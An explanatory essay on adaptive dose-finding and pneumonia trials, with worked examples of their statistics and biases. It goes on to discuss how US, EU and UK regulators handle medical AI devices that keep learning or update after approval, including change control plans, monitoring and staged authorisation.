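The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, assumes that the risk of side effects rises with the dose along a curve of known shape. After each group of patients, it updates the curve using all the results so far.

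In a hypothetical trial, doctors are choosing among four doses of a drug and want the one at which about 25% of patients have a serious side effect. They guess that the rates for doses 1 to 4 are 4%, 9%, 25% and 49%. In their model, the rate for a dose with guess s is s^θ, where θ = 1 means that the guesses are right, θ = 0.5 that the drug is more toxic than guessed, and θ = 2 that it is less toxic. The doctors consider the three values equally likely. They start at dose 2, keeping dose 1 in reserve, and one of the first three patients has a serious side effect.

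At dose 2, the three versions of the model predict side-effect rates of 30%, 9% and 0.81%. For a predicted rate p, the probability of one side effect in three patients is proportional to p(1 − p)², which gives 0.147, 0.075 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum gives the three versions new probabilities of 64%, 32.5% and 3.5%. The doctors then average the three predictions for each dose, weighted by these probabilities.

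| Dose | Expected rate before the trial | After one side effect in three patients | After none in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 13% | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 48% | 62% | 41% |

Dose 2 now has the rate closest to 25%, so the next patients get that dose too. If none of the three had had a side effect, the doctors would have moved up to dose 3. Real trials use a continuous range of values for θ. They also usually forbid skipping an untried dose, in case the curve has the wrong shape.

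Unlike SafeOpt, which tries to avoid every unsafe test, this method aims for a dose that seriously harms a quarter of the people who take it. Cancer patients with few options may accept that risk if a higher dose gives them a better chance, but nobody could ask healthy volunteers to accept it. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists the method among the available designs but notes that the highest tolerable dose of a modern targeted cancer drug may not be the best one to develop.

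### Adaptive trials now

REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, began enrolling patients in 2016 and has no fixed end date. It studies several questions at once, such as which antibiotic to use and whether to give steroids, and randomises patients separately for each question. As results come in, the organisers can assign more patients to the treatments that are doing better. They close a question when the probability that one treatment is better passes a preset threshold. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the arthritis drug tocilizumab passed a threshold of 99%, and 28% of patients who received it died in hospital, compared with 36% of controls.

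In June 2020, the investigators of another trial, RECOVERY, announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths from Covid-19. That evidence ended equipoise, so the REMAP-CAP investigators stopped randomising Covid-19 patients to go without steroids, although their own results had not reached the threshold.

Changing the share of patients who get each treatment during a trial can make a useless treatment look good. Suppose a treatment has no effect. The first 100 patients are split evenly between it and the control, and 40% of each group die. By luck the treatment looks slightly better at an early check, so 80 of the next 100 patients get it. General care has improved by then, and only 20% of each group die. Over the whole trial, 36 of 130 treated patients die (28%), compared with 24 of 70 controls (34%). Comparing patients only with others from the same period removes this error.

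The draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) calls this sort of bias perhaps the most concerning problem with such designs. It comes from ICH, the body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The guideline asks researchers to specify every possible adaptation before the trial starts, keep adaptations few and justify them. It discourages the original, non-random form of play-the-winner, in which the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure, because doctors can predict the next assignment. *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (2025) examines another precaution, a period of equal allocation before any adapting starts, called a burn-in. A burn-in would have given the Michigan trial more than one control patient.

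Drug companies broadly welcomed the ICH draft but complained that it requires more justification for adaptive designs than for ordinary ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Requiring more seems reasonable after the ECMO trials, at least for designs that change who gets which treatment.

The FDA's draft addresses the other weakness of the Michigan trial, its reliance on old records. It allows researchers to combine earlier data with a trial's own results, as the makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, did before its approval in 2022. But the earlier data must be relevant. In the Harvard trial, the death rate predicted from past patients was more than twice the actual rate.

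### A device that never stops learning

A trial has a protocol, an end and the participants' consent. Of these, the protocol is fairly easy to provide for a device that keeps learning. Its designers can write down which settings it may change, by how much and how often, and who must approve a larger change. The McGill insulin system had a limit of this kind, and regulators have begun to ask for something similar from devices that change after approval.

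Ending an experiment is harder for a controller that keeps learning. The REMAP-CAP trial also runs indefinitely, but each of its comparisons ends, and patients then get the better treatment. An insulin controller could likewise compare two breakfast doses for four weeks, adopt the better one and stop. But the patient's sensitivity to insulin may change by the following winter, so the controller would have to repeat the comparison. Each comparison would require real uncertainty about which dose is better.

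A learning device has one ethical advantage over the ECMO trials. A patient whose device tests a dose today may get better doses next month, whereas the infant who died in Michigan gained nothing from the experiment. This advantage shrinks if the maker pools data from many patients, because some of them will then bear risks mainly for others' benefit.

Consent is the hardest of the three for such a device. A consent form can describe the treatments a trial compares, but not a policy that the device hasn't learned yet. Patients could instead agree to a range of doses and a maximum number of test doses a month, and the maker would have to ask again before changing either. Patients would also need a way to withdraw, but they can't simply hand back an implanted stimulator, so withdrawing would have to mean freezing the policy or returning to a fixed setting that they know they can tolerate.

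A learning device would also need someone to do the job of the monitoring committee. ICH strongly recommends that only the committee and an independent group of statisticians see results broken down by treatment while a trial is running. The company that sells a learning device will usually hold all the data, and a single patient's doctor sees too few cases to notice if one test dose in a thousand does serious harm.

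## Rules for medical devices that change after approval

Before selling a medical device, a company usually has to give a regulator evidence that the device is safe and effective. That evidence comes from one version of the device. If the device later learns a different policy, patients are using a version that the regulator never assessed. A new application for every important change is workable for a device that changes every few years, but a controller that updates its policy every night could need 365 applications a year. KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates such technology under a framework from 1976. American and European lawmakers have therefore let regulators approve some changes in advance.

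### Locked, updated and learning software

Locked software always gives the same output for the same input. It can still respond to a patient, as the adaptive brain stimulators do.

Manufacturers often update locked software by training a new version on more data and testing it before release. Each version then stays fixed until the next release. Software that learns at the bedside changes while patients are using it, and no person checks the new version before it takes effect. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) uses the term "continuous learning" for any change to an AI model that software puts into effect automatically. This definition is broad enough to include an update that a company could develop and test in its own offices and then have install itself.

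Some systems are hard to classify. In the McGill insulin trial, each patient's dose settings changed weekly, with a clinician's approval for large changes, but the method for calculating them stayed the same. A regulator could treat that method as the product and approve it once. The manufacturer would then have to show that the method leads to safe settings in many different patients, which is harder than showing that one set of settings is safe.

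### The US change plan

In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that a manufacturer can modify a device without a new application if the change follows a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA had proposed such plans in 2019 and calls them predetermined change control plans. It issued detailed guidance in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with a version that also recommends that a plan have the same three parts.

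1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will develop, test and install the new version, and sets the results that the version must achieve. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes four topics for the protocol: the data, the retraining, the evaluation of performance and the procedure for updating.
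3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

In draft guidance for medical devices in general, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA asked that a plan include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". StarFish Medical, a device design company, lists suitable changes, such as making a program more accurate, letting it read images from another type of scanner, or adjusting it for a particular group of patients. The intended use has to stay the same. The manufacturer also has to say whether an update will go to every device or only to certain sites.

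The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. They should also represent the patients who will use the device. These precautions help reveal distribution shift between hospitals.

The table applies these rules to an invented app that advises adults with diabetes on insulin doses. The answers are judgements about how the guidance would probably apply.

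| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the glucose forecast on records from more adults | Yes, if the new version passes the agreed tests |
| Accept readings from a second brand of glucose sensor | Yes, with tests using that sensor |
| Advise children | No, because the app's intended use is for adults |
| Control a pump directly, without asking the patient | Probably not, because the app would no longer just give advice |
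| Try any dose that might be informative | No, because the manufacturer can't specify and test the change beforehand |

If a change falls outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer needs a new application. It also needs one to release a version that fails the agreed tests. Changing the plan requires a new submission too, according to RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals. The law firm Knobbe Martens says the labelling must disclose that the device has a plan and describe the changes made under it.

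A device that learned continuously would have to carry out the modification protocol by itself. It could train a new version, score it on stored test data and install it only if it passed. This is feasible for a glucose forecast, because the software can compare the forecast with recorded glucose levels. It is much harder for a dosing policy because, as the sepsis research showed, records don't reveal what would have happened to patients on doses they never received.

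### Whether any authorised device learns continuously

GE HealthCare's radiotherapy planning program, MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, has a change plan. Before treatment, someone has to outline the tumour and the healthy organs around it on a scan, which can take hours by hand. The program draws these outlines automatically, and the new version adds models for the brain and pelvis. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The change plan lets GE HealthCare release further updates without a new 510(k) application. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), a blog post, calls this one of the first major uses of a change plan in radiotherapy.

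The "self-updating" program appears to receive planned releases that install automatically, rather than learning from each patient, since Yesil Science says that hospitals will have to rely on the developer's internal validation of the updates. The program also suits this kind of plan better than an insulin controller would. A clinician can compare an outline with the scan before any radiation reaches the patient, whereas the effect of an insulin dose becomes clear only after the patient has taken it.

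In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the US market were locked. The FDA's guidance allows continuous learning, so the agency may have since authorised a device that keeps learning. Neither the GE program nor the brain stimulator that the FDA approved in 2025 is a clear example.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But much as under the American plan, a change to a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the manufacturer fixed it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment.

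Article 15 requires manufacturers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Manufacturers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

Suppose a program advises doctors which patients to test for a disease. Two groups each contain 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. Because of a bias in its original training data, the program recommends tests for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it chooses no better than chance within each group, doctors find about 80 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. A program that learns from the number of recorded cases will estimate that the first group has twice the risk, and may recommend even more tests for that group.

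Doctors could break this loop by testing some randomly chosen patients whatever the program recommends. Such exploration may be acceptable for a blood test, but a similar loop in a drug-dosing system might be impossible to correct without giving some patients doses other than the ones the system calculates to be best.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices because the EU postponed them in a regulation published in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, they will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the requirements in Article 15, and assessors under Article 43 have little to check until those requirements apply. Existing EU law on medical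 devices still applies in the meantime.

The new regulation may discourage manufacturers from improving their devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design after the deadline. A manufacturer with an ageing program could therefore save money by leaving it unchanged, even if retraining would make it safer.

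The rules could change again before 2028. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission will be able to limit how the AI Act applies where other laws, including those on medical devices, already impose similar requirements.

### When small changes add up

The UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), supports change plans, but UK law doesn't yet formally provide for them. In February 2026 the agency held a workshop with companies, clinicians and researchers to discuss how the plans could work. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, which are not MHRA policy.

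They agreed strongly that regulators need to consider the combined effect of small changes. In an invented example, a program detects 95% of tumours. Its plan permits an update that reduces false alarms, as long as the detection rate falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates, the program may detect only 85% of tumours, although every update passed. The plan could prevent this by comparing every new version with the one the regulator originally approved.

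The FDA has a partial safeguard of this kind. When a manufacturer applies for 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan, it must use the version from before any changes under the plan. But the standard can still move because, as RAPS reports, other manufacturers can compare their devices with the changed version once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

Frequent updates also give a bad version more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a test wrongly passes a harmful version 5% of the time. If a manufacturer tests 20 harmful versions, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At two versions a year, testing 20 would take ten years, but at one every night it would take less than three weeks. Most versions may be improvements, but a device that updates every night still needs a much stricter test than one that changes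 twice a year.

The workshop participants didn't think regulators could judge a change by its technical size. Moving a decimal point on a display might be a trivial change to the code and still lead to a dangerous mistake. Extending a device from adults to children would probably require a new assessment, and so might reducing human oversight. Some participants worried that continuous training would count as one significant change after another. Some wanted the regulator to oversee most changes, while others preferred lighter rules even for significant ones.

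They did think that a plan shouldn't include any change whose effects the manufacturer can't monitor well enough, but nobody has yet defined how much monitoring is enough. This principle would be hard to apply to rare diseases. One of the workshop's examples was Eye2Gene, a research tool that helps identify inherited eye diseases from scans and genetic data. With so few patients, its developers could wait a long time to find out whether an update had made it worse. A device that learned separately for each patient would have a similar problem, since only that patient's results would show whether its latest policy was safe.

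### Learner plates for new AI models

On 10 September 2026, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, published 44 recommendations. It concluded that the existing rules suit products that change little and can be reliably assessed at a single point in time. It asked the MHRA to create clear ways of authorising planned changes in advance.

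Its most distinctive proposal is staged authorisation, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. New AI models would first work under close supervision and strict limits, and would get fuller authorisation only after performing safely in real use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first users could be healthcare providers that can show they are ready to manage the technology. These providers would apply extra risk controls and collect the evidence for full authorisation.

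The approach resembles the first human trials of a drug and, like them, can involve too few patients to rule out uncommon harms. By the rule of three, even if 300 supervised patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100. The comparison with a learner driver also fits locked devices better than learning ones, because a model that keeps learning may be very different, and possibly worse, a year after it passes the supervised stage.

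To help address this, the Commission recommended continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use. It also recommended more regular performance reports, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and a way for the public to look up each device's safety information. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would specify who is responsible for controlling each risk, so that frontline staff don't have to deal with all of them.

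On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out its first steps on each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Accepting them does not by itself make them law. The same day, the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of its AI Airlock programme, which will study how to monitor AI devices after approval, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

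### Freeze the device or let it change

The main argument for allowing changes is that a frozen device can perform worse after distribution shift, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) warns that a model that did well in tests at one hospital may do worse at another, and that the decline can go unnoticed for months. The chief executive of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI systems in the National Health Service (NHS), told the Commission's press office that performance can change in routine use. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, and neither source says how often performance declines or by how much. But the Commission agreed that AI models need continuing maintenance to stay safe.

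The argument against allowing changes is that nobody measures the results well enough to notice a bad change. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start. Twelve had posted results, and only three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

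The other devices may still have been tested. Manufacturers may have shown that their programs measure or detect something accurately, and Lunde's search could have missed trials that didn't name the product. Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. Accuracy and time saved may be enough for a program that outlines organs for a clinician to check. But for a controller that chooses drug doses, a regulator mainly needs to know how it affects patients.

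The count measures research on devices, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of monitoring, but it does show that most devices lack a baseline. If nobody has measured how patients fare with the original version, it will be hard to tell whether they do worse after an update.

Even with a baseline, detecting a decline takes time. Suppose a program that used to detect 90% of cases of a disease now detects only 80%. A hospital that wants an 80% chance of noticing this, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, has to check about 70 patients who have the disease. If it sees ten such patients a month, this takes seven months, and staff must establish the correct diagnosis for each one, including those the program missed. By then, a program that updated itself every night would have had about 200 versions. The measured detection rate would be an average over all of them, so it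 would not show whether the current version was safe.

Several hospitals could find the answer sooner by combining their results, but only if they all used the same version, which they would not if the program learned separately at each hospital. Monitoring also takes staff and money. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a charity that researched public opinion for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do it. Harvey similarly argues that the new approach will benefit patients only if regulators enforce monitoring and someone pays for it.

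Both sides have a good case, but weak monitoring is also a reason to worry about frozen devices, since their performance may decline without anyone noticing. Planned releases are the best compromise for now. They let the manufacturer retrain a program as it becomes outdated, and they keep each version in use long enough for hospitals to learn how it performs. The manufacturer must keep the previous version available in case the new one performs worse.

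Continuous learning may become acceptable sooner for devices that measure their own results quickly. An insulin controller with a sensor gets 288 glucose readings a day, so it could detect within days that a new policy was keeping glucose too high. Showing that the policy didn't cause severe hypoglycaemia would take far longer, because severe hypoglycaemia is rare. A regulator could reasonably let such a controller adjust its doses slightly within a range already shown to be safe for that patient, and require a person to approve any change outside that range.
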